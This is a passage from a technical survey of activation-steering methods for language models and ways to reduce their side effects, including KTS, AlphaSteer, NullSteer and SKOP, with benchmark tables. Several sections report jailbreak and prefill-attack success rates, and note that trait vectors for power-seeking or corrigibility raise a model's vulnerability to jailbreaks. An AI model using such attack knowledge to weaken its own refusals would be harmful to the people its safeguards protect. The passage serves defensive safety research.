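where P₀ is the original model without steering, P_θ,v is the model in training with vector v added, and the average runs over benign prompts x and many vectors v. At zero loss, the steered model would respond to those prompts exactly as the original does unsteered.

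A training step goes as follows:

1. Choose an unpleasant concept, such as crime or anger, and build a difference-of-means vector from 5 to 10 sentence pairs that contrast it with harmless topics such as tennis.
2. Multiply the vector by a random strength between −c and c.
3. Add it to the model in training, run both models on a batch of 16 ordinary chat examples, and update the weights to reduce the loss.

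They left the vector out of one batch in eight so that the model would also stay close to the original when unsteered. They updated only small low-rank matrices added to the existing weights (LoRA), and training on 200,000 examples took about 12 hours on one GPU. They then steered the trained model with a different vector, the average difference between activations for refusals and for harmful answers.

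This objective trains the model to reduce the effect of steering vectors, which might make steering fail on jailbreaks too. Stickland and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that steering still works because jailbreaks look unlike the chat prompts used in training. KTS therefore needs the reduced effect to generalise to ordinary prompts outside the training set but not to jailbreaks, and the loss does not enforce that distinction.

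They tested manual jailbreak prompts and a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

| Model | Strength | Jailbreak success | Prefill success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
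| KTS | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KTS | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KTS | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At matched effect, KTS helps more with jailbreaks than with prefill attacks. To bring jailbreak success down to about 17.7%, the original model needs strength 0.75 and its MT-Bench score falls to 4.67, while the KTS model scores 6.43. To bring prefill success down to 74%, both models need strength 0.75, and the KTS model loses 1.46 points from its own unsteered MT-Bench score, compared with 1.86 for the original. KTS may also weaken the target effect. At strength 0.5, steering reduced prefill success by six percentage points in the original model and by two in the KTS model, though with 50 requests that is a difference of only two answers.

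Ordinary safety fine-tuning did better than KTS on this task. The same group spent 50 minutes training the original model on 768 examples with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another. Without any steering, the resulting model matched the KTS model at strength 0.5 on MT-Bench (6.43), with jailbreak success of 14.3% instead of 17.7% and prefill success of 78% instead of 88%. Merging the two sets of weight changes and steering lightly reduced jailbreak success to 13.5%, with an MT-Bench score of 6.30. According to the abstract, the best combination prevents 44% of attacks, but a fall from 20.3% to 13.5% is a reduction of a third.

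KTS does have the advantage that one training run serves several vectors. Stickland and colleagues steered the same KTS model against sycophancy and tested it on an existing version of TruthfulQA (a multiple-choice test built on common misconceptions) in which the user suggests a randomly chosen answer to each question. Steering at strength 1 reduced how often the original model chose the suggested answer from 71% to 41%, and how often the KTS model did from 68% to 35%. The steered KTS model answered 41% of questions correctly and scored 6.61 on MT-Bench, compared with 37% and 6.45 for the steered original. It also did better on all three measures at strength 1.5. So training on vectors for crime and anger also helped with a vector for an unrelated behaviour. However, this vector does little harm to the original model at strength 1, so there was little damage to prevent.

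### Putting the penalty on the vector

A developer who does not want to change the model can put the penalty on the vector instead:

minimise over v:  L_target(v) + λ · E[D(x)]

L_target is low when the steered model shows the desired behaviour, and D(x) is the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models on a prompt x from the retain set. L_target alone determines the best v when λ = 0, and the best v shrinks towards zero as λ grows.

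If the direction of v stays fixed, raising λ only shrinks v. Suppose the effect grows in proportion to strength and the divergence grows with the square of strength. Doubling λ then halves the best strength, which halves the effect and quarters the divergence. Lowering α would do the same without any optimisation. A penalty therefore improves on plain steering only if it changes the direction of v to one that reaches the target with less disturbance to the retain set.

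A penalty on unintended changes can also suppress the intended one. *The Halt Vector* (2026) trains the effect of a steering vector into a model's weights to shorten its reasoning. One experiment added a penalty on movement away from the intended direction. At a penalty weight of 16, the model moved along that direction only half a percent as far as it did with no penalty, and none of the penalty weights tried gave an acceptable result. The paper calls this an uninformative null, because the model never moved far enough to show whether such a penalty could help.

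The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. Suppose the unsteered model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. One steered model lowers the second token's probability to nearly zero, while another raises the third's well above 0.01.

| Steered probabilities | D(original ‖ steered) | D(steered ‖ original) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
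| 0.30, 0.29, 0.41 | 0.48 | 1.22 |

D(original ‖ steered) is large when steering removes something the model would normally say, such as a caveat. D(steered ‖ original) is large when steering introduces something the model would almost never say, such as a remark about weddings in an answer about tax. The two are nearly equal for small changes, so the choice matters mainly for strong steering. KTS uses D(steered ‖ original).

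Over a whole reply, the order also determines which model writes the text being compared. D(original ‖ steered) averages over replies from the original model, and D(steered ‖ original) over replies from the steered model. *CANS* (2026), which rescales individual neurons instead of adding a vector, uses the original model's replies to general-purpose prompts. A developer can sample these once and reuse them. But they contain none of the text that a steered model writes after it starts to deviate from the original, so the penalty does not measure its behaviour from that point. *CANS* still found that divergence on general prompts was related to capability on downstream tasks, which gives some support for using the divergence as a proxy.

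A full KL penalty discourages every change in the output, including changes that the steering may need. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses a narrower penalty, designed to preserve a model's refusal of harmful requests during steering. The method starts from an existing vector and optimises a replacement with three terms. An effect term keeps the replacement's outputs close to those of the original vector on prompts where the target behaviour is active. A safety term penalises any drop in the probability of refusal on harmful prompts, counting only tokens that signal a refusal. A third term discourages new refusals of benign requests. Because the safety term covers only refusals, it does not protect unrelated abilities such as arithmetic.

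### Minimally Invasive Steering

In September 2026, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, applied the penalty to the same prompt that they were steering. They add a separate vector u_t at each position t of the reply, just before the model converts its last hidden state into token scores, and optimise all these vectors afresh for each prompt. The ideal objective is

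maximise over u:  E[R(x, y)] − λ D(π_u ‖ π_ref)

where R is the reward for reply y to prompt x, π_u is the steered model and π_ref the unsteered one. The divergence is hard to optimise directly, because each vector changes which tokens come next and so affects all the later terms. Estimating that influence from sampled replies is noisy.

At each position, the surrogate replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic approximation: half the variance of the changes in token scores, weighted by the unsteered probabilities. Raising every score by the same amount gives a penalty of zero, as it should, since the probabilities don't change. With two equally likely tokens, raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.005, almost exactly the true divergence. With changes of 1, the surrogate gives 0.5, while the true value is 0.33. The approximation is therefore good for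 gentle steering but unreliable for strong steering, as Entesari and colleagues point out. They estimate the weights once, from the first batch of replies, when all the vectors are still zero.

The method runs for 16 or 32 rounds, each of which samples 16 or 32 replies, scores them and adjusts the vectors. It then returns the best reply found. The baseline, best-of-N, samples the same number of replies from the unsteered model and keeps the best. The comparison used four models with 1.2 to 14 billion parameters. All four were tested on open-ended questions scored by a reward model, and three were also tested on programming problems scored by unit tests. The new method had the highest average reward in five of the seven settings and tied with best-of-N for the highest in a sixth. On the smallest model, it passed 73.9% of the unit tests, compared with 70.3% for best-of-N.

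They measured divergence on 100 open-ended prompts with the smallest model, adding up the KL divergence over all tokens of a reply:

| Method | Reward | Total KL |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | not applicable |

The surrogate penalty cut divergence by 71% compared with no penalty, without reducing the reward. It also gave lower divergence and a higher reward than penalising the KL divergence directly. Noise in the direct estimate may explain this, but the experiment does not establish it. The length penalty almost eliminated both divergence and the benefit of steering, which suggests that its weight was too high for a fair comparison. "Minimally invasive" is a relative term here, since a total divergence of 47.5 over replies of at most 512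 tokens averages at least 0.09 per token.

These results measure the quality of the steered reply and provide little evidence about capability loss elsewhere. The vectors are used for one prompt and then discarded, so they cannot harm unrelated requests. The method requires hundreds of sampled replies for every answer. The reward model that guided the optimisation also scored the open-ended replies, so part of the gain could come from exploiting its flaws.

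### Using KL to set strength and layer

KL divergence can also guide steering with an ordinary vector. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, wanted reasoning models to write shorter chains of thought, the working that they produce before an answer. They averaged the activation differences between 50 pairs of concise and verbose solutions, and chose the strength γ from a bound on the divergence at a single token:

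D(original ‖ steered) ≤ ¼a²γ² + ¼Laγ³ + (1/16)L²γ⁴

Here a measures how much the token scores change per unit of strength for a small push, and L limits how fast that rate changes as the push grows. They set the right-hand side to a budget of 0.001 and solve for γ, dropping the last term and shrinking the answer slightly to make up for it. When L is negligible, the result is γ = 2√0.001/a. They estimate a as the median over 50 calibration activations and L as the 95th percentile, so the budget is not guaranteed to hold for every token.

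| Model | Test | Accuracy before → after | Tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 88.8% → 89.0% | 3,984 → 1,543 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.6% → 88.6% | 1,080 → 536 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 89.2% → 89.2% | 3,554 → 2,353 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 89.1% → 89.3% | 2,610 → 850 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 93.8% → 94.2% | 4,508 → 2,222 |
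| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.5% → 96.4% | 1,530 → 830 |

Accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 points throughout. When steering strength was varied on the Qwen model, accuracy began to fall close to the calculated strength. A vector built from one of the two tests also worked on the other, with a loss of 0.2 points. Both tests cover mathematics, so the results show that the method preserves the skill it was calibrated on, but not whether it preserves other skills.

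In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applies the model's output matrix to the activations at each layer and steers at the layer where the correct next token most often ranks first. To check this choice, Billa divides the gain in the target token's probability by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, the chosen layer was usually 23 or 24 of 26. For continuing sequences such as the days of the week, the ratio there was 1.31, compared with zero at the middle layer, a common default. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 compared with 0.09. The middle layer scored badly because steering there had almost no effect, so the comparison gives little evidence about which layer causes more side effects.

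The ratio is also a poor guide when strengths differ. If the effect grows in proportion to strength and the divergence with its square, halving the strength doubles the ratio, so steering that does almost nothing scores best. In Billa's results, for example, the vector for odd and even numbers raised the target probability by only 0.006 and scored 3.4, while the vector for continents raised it by 0.198 and scored 3.3. Comparing layers at the same effect and choosing the one with the lowest divergence would avoid the problem. Across concepts, longer vectors almost always had higher divergence (rank correlation 0.96), so vector length explains most of the differences in damage. All the tests had one-token answers.

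### What a low divergence can miss

Small divergences at each token can add up to a large change over a long chain of thought. Under the budget Azizi and colleagues used, steering changes the relative odds of any two tokens by at most about 9% at a typical position, yet the Qwen model's solutions to MATH500 became 61% shorter. A divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 4 over 4,000 tokens, which is enough to make whole solutions look very different. Some positions probably exceeded the budget too. The shortening was intended and did no harm, but a developer who had checked only the next token on short prompts would have expected almost no change.

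Averages can also hide damage at critical points. A mean divergence of 0.01 over a 1,000-token solution could come from 990 unchanged tokens and ten with a divergence of 1. If one of the ten is a digit that later steps rely on, the answer can be wrong. In *The Halt Vector*, two ways of distilling steering into the weights lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 74.0% and 75.0%, while shortening the reasoning by only 7% and 21% respectively. These results don't test a KL penalty, but they show that accuracy can fall seriously even when the length of the reasoning changes modestly.

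The other limit is the retain set's coverage. KTS trained the model on general chat, and its main capability test, MT-Bench, also uses chat questions, so the results are weak evidence of how the method affects long proofs or languages missing from the training data. When the penalty applies to the vector, the obvious fix is to add more kinds of prompt to the retain set. With KTS, this could weaken steering on jailbreaks, because steering still worked on them only as long as they looked different from the prompts on which the model had learned to ignore it.

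## Projecting out the directions that unrelated tasks use

A KL penalty measures how much a steering vector changes the model's outputs on ordinary prompts, but it does not identify which part of the vector causes the change. Several groups argue that this part lies along a few directions, which a developer can find and remove from the vector. Removing them preserves the target effect only if that effect lies mostly along other directions.

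The deletion is a projection. To remove a direction u, of length 1, from a vector v, subtract the part of v that lies along it:

v − (u · v)u

Removing several perpendicular directions means doing this for each of them.

### Projecting a vector and projecting a map

Researchers use projection in two ways, which affect ordinary inputs very differently. One is to project the steering vector once and add what is left to every activation. The other is to replace the vector with a linear map, a matrix that computes a separate change for each activation, and project each activation before applying the map.

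A three-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose that activations from neutral prompts (benign activations) always have a third coordinate of zero. The activation (2, 1, 0) is benign, and (2, 1, 3) comes from a harmful request that the model should refuse. The steering vector is (6, 3, 3). The projection P sets the first two coordinates to zero and keeps the third.

Projecting the steering vector gives (0, 0, 3), which the developer adds to both activations. The map instead computes

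h′ = h + MPh

where M is a matrix. Ph is (0, 0, 0) for the benign activation and (0, 0, 3) for the harmful one. If the third column of M is (2, 1, 1), the map adds nothing to the benign activation and adds 3 × (2, 1, 1) = (6, 3, 3) to the harmful one.

| Activation | After adding the projected vector | After applying the map |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0), benign | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 0) |
| (2, 1, 3), harmful | (2, 1, 6) | (8, 4, 6) |

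The projected vector moves the benign activation to (2, 1, 3), where the harmful request started. If later layers detect harmful requests by the third coordinate, the model may now refuse an ordinary question. The map does not change the benign activation, but it adds the whole steering vector to the harmful one, including the vector's components in the benign plane, because P restricts only the map's input and not its output.

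Projecting a fixed vector can still prevent damage if the components that remain do not affect later layers. For example, a layer that used only the first two coordinates would give the same output for (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 3). So projecting a map requires knowing which directions ordinary activations occupy, while projecting a vector requires knowing which directions affect later layers.

### Null-space maps

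Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, built a map of this kind to make models refuse harmful requests. The name "null-space steering" comes from the set of directions that benign activations do not use, which is the null space of a matrix containing those activations. The construction has four steps:

1. Record the activations of many benign prompts at the steering layer, and store them as the columns of a matrix H_b.
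2. Compute the eigenvectors of H_b H_bᵀ. Each eigenvalue measures how much the benign activations use that direction.
3. Build P so that it keeps the directions with the smallest eigenvalues and deletes the rest.
4. Record activations H_m from harmful prompts, and choose M to minimise ‖MPH_m − R‖² + a‖MP‖².

Every column of R is the refusal vector, so the first term makes the map add roughly that vector to each harmful activation. The second term keeps the map's entries small. This is regularised least squares, which has an exact solution, so the map needs no gradient training. At inference, the developer multiplies the map's output by a steering strength.

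In practice, benign activations have no exact null space. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and the activations of the roughly 14,000 benign prompts that Sheng and colleagues used will almost certainly have some component along all of them. AlphaSteer therefore treats the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as unused, which would be about 2,460 of the 4,096. Benign activations still have small components in these directions, so they are steered slightly. In the three-dimensional example, a benign activation of (2, 1, 0.3) would get a tenth of the steering vector. The map thus resembles a conditional gate that opens gradually, without a threshold.

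Choosing a larger share of directions gives the map more information for telling harmful prompts apart, but also lets more of the push reach benign ones. Benign prompts that differ from those in the sample may have large components in directions the sample hardly used, so the eigenvalues provide no guarantee for them.

Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer made models much safer against jailbreaks without compromising their general capabilities, in comparisons that included a plain refusal vector and a conditional gate. However, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that AlphaSteer had a worse trade-off than its own method, a gate that multiplies the steering vector by a separate number for each token. It varied the strength of both methods and plotted the trade-off against MMLU accuracy. AlphaSteer did worse on all three models, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B. As part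 of the explanation, the paper says that AlphaSteer depends on three linked estimates and is harder to interpret, but being hard to interpret would not by itself make a method perform worse. The comparison comes from a competing group that reimplemented AlphaSteer, but it covers the whole trade-off curve rather than a single steering strength.

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, applied the idea to models that accept images as well as text. Their method, NullSteer, estimates the null space in the same way from benign pairs of images and prompts. The columns of R are activations recorded while the model refuses, and the objective has a third term:

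minimise over M:  ‖MPH_m − R‖² + a‖MP‖² + b‖MPH_m − V‖²

V contains directions associated with harmful image content. To find them, Zhu and colleagues mask the most influential parts of an image and record how the activation changes. As printed, the third term is smallest when the map's output equals V, so it encourages the map to move activations along V, the opposite of what they say it does. Their closed-form solution does not match the printed objective either. P alone protects benign inputs, so neither problem affects that protection.

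Zhu and colleagues tested NullSteer on Qwen2-VL-7B, MiniGPT-4-13B and LLaVA-v1.5-13B. Under the strongest attack on MiniGPT-4, 7.3% of jailbreaks succeeded against NullSteer, compared with 9.1% against an earlier steering defence and 37.3% against a defence that converts unsafe images into text. They measured side effects with MM-Vet and MM-Bench, two tests of reasoning about images, and report performance comparable to the unsteered models'.

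Null-space maps suit refusal because developers want a model to refuse only harmful requests, whose activations differ from those of ordinary requests. Developers who want a more truthful model want steering to affect ordinary questions too, but the map adds almost nothing there. For traits like truthfulness, the remaining option is to remove the part of the steering vector that interferes with unrelated tasks.

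### How steering diverts attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, looked for the harmful part in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. A head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k_j for each token so far. It scores each token by q · k_j / √d, where d is the number of entries in q. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head collects information from the tokens in proportion to these weights.

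Query-space steering adds αv to the query instead of to the residual stream. This changes the score of token j by α(v · k_j)/√d. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, so only changes in the gaps between scores matter. For two tokens a and b, the gap changes by

(α/√d) v · (k_a − k_b)

This formula describes everything the added vector does to the head. A vector added to the residual stream is harder to analyse because it affects queries, keys and the rest of each layer at once.

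Attention is usually concentrated on a few tokens. In contexts averaging about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. They call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. On ordinary prompts, steering with a power-seeking vector at strength 4 moved at least a tenth of a head's total attention from the focus tokens to the tail in 31% of cases, counting each head at each generation step as one case.

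When steered towards power-seeking, the model failed to solve a GSM8K question that gives the cost of a pizza delivery as $15 and asks for the total with a tip. It replied that it could not solve the problem because the cost of the pizza was not provided.

### Blocking all changes in attention

Luo and colleagues first tried to prevent steering from changing attention on ordinary prompts at all. They collected keys from such prompts, found the directions along which the keys varied most, and deleted them from the steering vector, in effect applying AlphaSteer's construction to keys. As they deleted more directions, scores on ARC, HellaSwag and GSM8K recovered, but the gain in truthfulness disappeared. Deleting directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variation in the keys removed most of the steering effect.

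Part of this result follows from the set-up, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that damage and effect cannot be separated. A query vector acts only by changing attention, so a vector that changes no attention weights has no effect of any kind. The new finding is that the effect disappeared early, while most of the variation in the keys was still untouched. The main directions along which keys differ are evidently also the ones that steering needs.

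### Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections

The next method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), is more selective. It tries to block only the changes that move attention between the focus tokens and the tail. Attention can still move among the focus tokens or within the tail.

To find the directions to delete, Luo and colleagues ran the unsteered model on a retain set of 4,000 neutral prompts, 1,000 each from GSM8K and three other datasets. For each head, they compared the keys of focus tokens a with those of tail tokens b and averaged the results into a key-difference matrix:

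Σ = E[(k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ]

The average squared change in the gap between focus and tail scores is then (α²/d) vᵀΣv. The eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a push disturbs the gap most. SKOP deletes just enough of them to account for 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues:

v′ = v − UUᵀv

The columns of U are the deleted eigenvectors.

Suppose, for example, that a head has two focus tokens, with keys (4, 1) and (4, −1), and 20 tail tokens, each with key (0, 0). The query is (1, 0). Without the division by √d, the focus tokens score 4 each and the tail tokens 0. The key differences are (4, 1) and (4, −1), so Σ has eigenvalues 16 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The first axis accounts for 94% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and SKOP deletes it, which changes a steering vector of (−0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5).

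| Query | First focus token | Second focus token | All 20 tail tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, (1, 0) | 42% | 42% | 15% |
| Steered, (0.5, 0.5) | 33% | 12% | 55% |
| Steered with SKOP, (1, 0.5) | 63% | 23% | 14% |

Ordinary steering moves over half of the attention to the tail, while SKOP leaves the tail's share almost unchanged. Under both methods, the first focus token gets 2.7 times as much attention as the second. Blocking all changes in attention would have required deleting both axes, which leaves nothing of the vector. Luo and colleagues suspect that most of SKOP's steering effect comes from shifts in attention among focus tokens, but they have not tested this directly.

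SKOP does not alter the vector in every head. Luo and colleagues give each head a risk score,

R = vᵀΣv / ‖v‖²

which measures how strongly a vector of fixed length would disturb the gap in that head. Most heads score close to zero. SKOP projects the vector in the riskiest 20% of heads and adds the original vector in the others. Projecting more heads brought no further recovery in capability and slightly weakened the steering. The calibration takes less than five minutes on one GPU, and the key-difference matrices can serve any number of steering vectors.

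### What SKOP preserved

Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and truthful answers on TruthfulQA. A judge model scored the first three from 1 to 4. They measured side effects on GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The last column of the table below is the average loss over these four tests, in points.

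| Method | Power-seeking | Corrigibility | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 1.94 | 46.1 | 75.2 | – |
| CAA (residual stream) | 2.49 | 2.79 | 76.8 | 14.0 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary query steering | 2.55 | 3.22 | 66.1 | 22.5 | 32.9 |
| Conditional gate | 2.04 | 2.28 | 58.2 | 41.8 | 20.7 |
| SADI (scales head outputs by input) | 2.58 | 2.49 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 14.1 |
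| Angular steering (rotates activations) | 2.13 | 2.18 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 9.8 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 3.19 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 4.1 |

SKOP reduced the average loss caused by ordinary query steering from 32.9 points to 4.1, with almost no change in the target effects. The GSM8K score still fell by 8.6 points, about a ninth of the unsteered score, even though GSM8K questions made up a quarter of the retain set.

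Luo and colleagues chose the strength that gave each method its largest target effect and reused it on the capability tests. The methods therefore differ in how strongly they steer, and some competitors may have been tested at needlessly harmful strengths. CAA, for example, reached 76.8 on TruthfulQA against SKOP's 65.9, and would probably lose much less capability at a strength that only matched SKOP's score. The table also doesn't show whether SKOP is better than SADI, because SADI had a larger effect on TruthfulQA and a smaller one on corrigibility. The comparison with ordinary query steering is sounder because the effects are nearly equal. SKOP also had larger effects and smaller losses than angular steering and the conditional gate.

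A set of control experiments on TruthfulQA, all at strength 4, gives better evidence. Capability here is the average of HellaSwag and GSM8K.

| Setting | TruthfulQA | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary query steering | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| No steering in the risky heads | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Shorter vectors in the risky heads | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

For the fourth row, Luo and colleagues kept the original directions of the vectors in the risky heads but shortened them to the length they have after SKOP's projection. The target effect was almost the same as with SKOP, but capability was 26 points lower. SKOP's advantage therefore comes from the directions it deletes, not just from shortening the vectors. SKOP still lowered capability by 10.3 points in this test.

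Another comparison steered the model towards power-seeking while it answered 100 GSM8K questions, using ordinary query steering and SKOP, both at strength 5. The power-seeking score was 2.50 with ordinary steering and 2.43 with SKOP, both far above the 1.15 without steering. SKOP was therefore still steering the model on the mathematics questions, whereas a gate that classified them as harmless would have turned steering off. Accuracy was 53% with ordinary steering, 70% with SKOP and 75% without steering. The share of answers that wrongly described information as missing was 11% with ordinary steering and 1% with SKOP.

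Diverted attention should do the most harm when the answer depends on one short passage in a long text. To test this, Luo and colleagues hid a fact in up to 16,000 tokens of other text and asked Llama-3.1-8B to retrieve it while a steering vector made the model put its whole reply in quotation marks.

| | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, no steering | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
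| Retrieval, ordinary query steering | 99.5% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Retrieval, SKOP | 99.8% | 95.0% | 88.2% |
| Quotation marks, ordinary query steering | 88.5% | 65.5% | 36.4% |
| Quotation marks, SKOP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 71.6% |

At 16,000 tokens, SKOP retrieved more facts than ordinary steering and steered about twice as effectively, so comparing the two at equal steering effect would not favour ordinary steering at the strength tested. At 1,000 tokens, both methods retrieved nearly all the facts and SKOP steered slightly less. The test covers only one model and one formatting instruction, but it suggests that short benchmark questions can understate how much steering harms performance on long documents.

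### Can harm and effect be separated?

Luo and colleagues also tested the deleted and retained parts of the vector separately, steering only the risky heads. The figures are changes from the unsteered model.

| Part of the vector | TruthfulQA | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | +8.4 | −29.1 |
| Part that SKOP keeps | +7.4 | −6.0 |
| Part that SKOP deletes | +1.7 | −18.4 |
| Deleted part, lengthened to match the kept part | +6.2 | −44.7 |

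The kept part produced 88% of the target effect and 21% of the capability loss. The deleted part caused most of the loss despite being much shorter. It also steered the behaviour fairly well once lengthened, but capability then fell by 7.2 points for each point gained on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.8 for the kept part. In these heads, deleting a few directions is well worth it because it removes most of the harm and little of the target effect.

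Luo and colleagues' results on Gemma-9B show most clearly how few directions to delete. They steered the model towards power-seeking and varied the number of directions deleted from each risky head. Capability is the average of the four tests in the main comparison.

| Directions deleted | Power-seeking | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 1.62 | 57.0 |
| 0 | 2.61 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 2.49 | 43.6 |
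| 8 | 2.25 | 48.3 |
| 44 (SKOP's default) | 2.25 | 50.0 |
| 180 | 2.09 | 50.6 |

Deleting two directions recovered 70% of the lost capability and removed 12% of the target effect. Deleting 42 more recovered another 14% of the lost capability and removed another 24% of the effect. This supports the view that much of the damage comes from very few directions, but also suggests that SKOP's default setting deletes too many on this model. The main Gemma results give ordinary query steering a power-seeking score of 1.93, not 2.61, so the share of the effect lost is uncertain, though the comparison between two and 44 directions does not depend on that score.

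An experiment on refusals approached separability from the other side, by starting with the vector and searching for the part that does harm. Vectors for harmless-sounding traits can make a model easier to jailbreak, and even one that only makes replies shorter raised the average success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B by 8 points. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, the full version of *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, look for a single direction u whose removal undoes this. They compute

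v* = v − (u · v)u

and rescale v* to the original length of v. They then solve a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise over u:  L_safety  subject to  L_effect ≤ ε and L_refusal ≤ 0

The safety, effect and false-refusal terms described in the previous section are constraints, and each has a weight in the training loss. The weight grows while the model violates the constraint and shrinks while the model satisfies it, so the developer sets a tolerance ε instead of tuning the weights by hand for each vector.

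Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The jailbreak rates below are averages over the three vectors and seven attack settings, three of which did not appear in training.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, no steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreaks, original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Jailbreaks, known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
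| Jailbreaks, learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Target effect kept with the learned direction removed | 105% | 88% | 113% |

Removing the direction that earlier research had linked to refusal helped only a little, while removing the learned direction eliminated nearly all of the added risk and kept most or all of the target effect. False refusals of everyday requests rose by at most half a point. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, they rose by up to 4.2 points compared with the original vector, mostly because that vector had pushed Llama's refusal rate below normal.

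Both constraints were necessary. For the corrigibility vector on Llama, dropping the constraint on false refusals raised them by 13 points. With neither constraint, they rose by 50 points and the model became less corrigible than it was before steering.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm to safety comes largely from a removable component along one direction. The optimisation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because removing one direction from a vector and rescaling can produce any other vector of the same length less than 90° away. For example, removing the component along (0.8, −0.6) from (1, 0) leaves (0.36, 0.48), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8), 53° from the original. Searching for a direction to remove is therefore nearly the same as searching freely for a better vector. The search shows that a vector with the same effect and much less harm to safety exists, which is what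 a developer needs, but it does not show that the harm was originally confined to one direction.

For the same reason, their experiment on the number of directions reveals little about geometry. They removed subspaces of one, two, four and eight dimensions, and found that one dimension gave the best balance of safety and effect. But removing any subspace from a single vector is equivalent to removing one direction, that of the vector's component in the subspace. All four settings could therefore reach the same vectors, so the differences between them must come from the optimisation. SKOP avoids this problem because it fixes its directions using neutral prompts before any steering vector is involved.

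A transfer test gives stronger evidence for a shared harmful component. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for the three traits on Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that was not used in training. The modified vector raised jailbreak success by 4.7 points, compared with 10.6 for the original, and its effect on sycophancy was no weaker. Removing a direction fitted to the sycophancy vector itself lowered jailbreak success further, to 5.5 points below the unsteered level. The harmful component therefore seems to be partly shared between vectors and partly specific to each.

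A small correction can remove much of the harm while keeping most of the target effect, but a larger one can weaken that effect considerably for little further benefit. On Qwen2.5-14B, the original power-seeking vector raised jailbreak success by 9.9 points. With the tightest tolerance ε, the corrected vector lowered it to 2.7 points below the unsteered level and kept 93% of the target effect. A tolerance ten times looser lowered jailbreak success by another 1.3 points, but the vector kept only 40% of its effect. SKOP showed a similar pattern on Gemma.

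Correcting the vectors did not reduce the harm to unrelated abilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the original vectors lowered GSM8K scores by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and adding the corrected vectors lowered them by 6.2 to 7.2 points.

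## Weighting each direction by how much it disturbs the model

Projection divides directions into those a steering vector may use and those it may not. Another approach treats directions as differing only in degree, because a push along almost any of them changes the model's output a little. A developer can give each direction a penalty based on how much it disturbs the output, then look for the change that reaches the target with the smallest total penalty. That change may still use a sensitive direction a little if the direction contributes enough to the target effect.

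### The cheapest step to a target

Let δ be the change to an activation, and let q be the direction in which the target effect grows fastest. For small changes the effect is qᵀδ (another way to write q · δ), and the developer wants it to equal some amount ρ. The disturbance is ½δᵀGδ, where G is a cost matrix. If G is diagonal, each diagonal entry is the price of moving along one axis. The problem is then

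minimise over δ:  ½ δᵀGδ  subject to  qᵀδ = ρ

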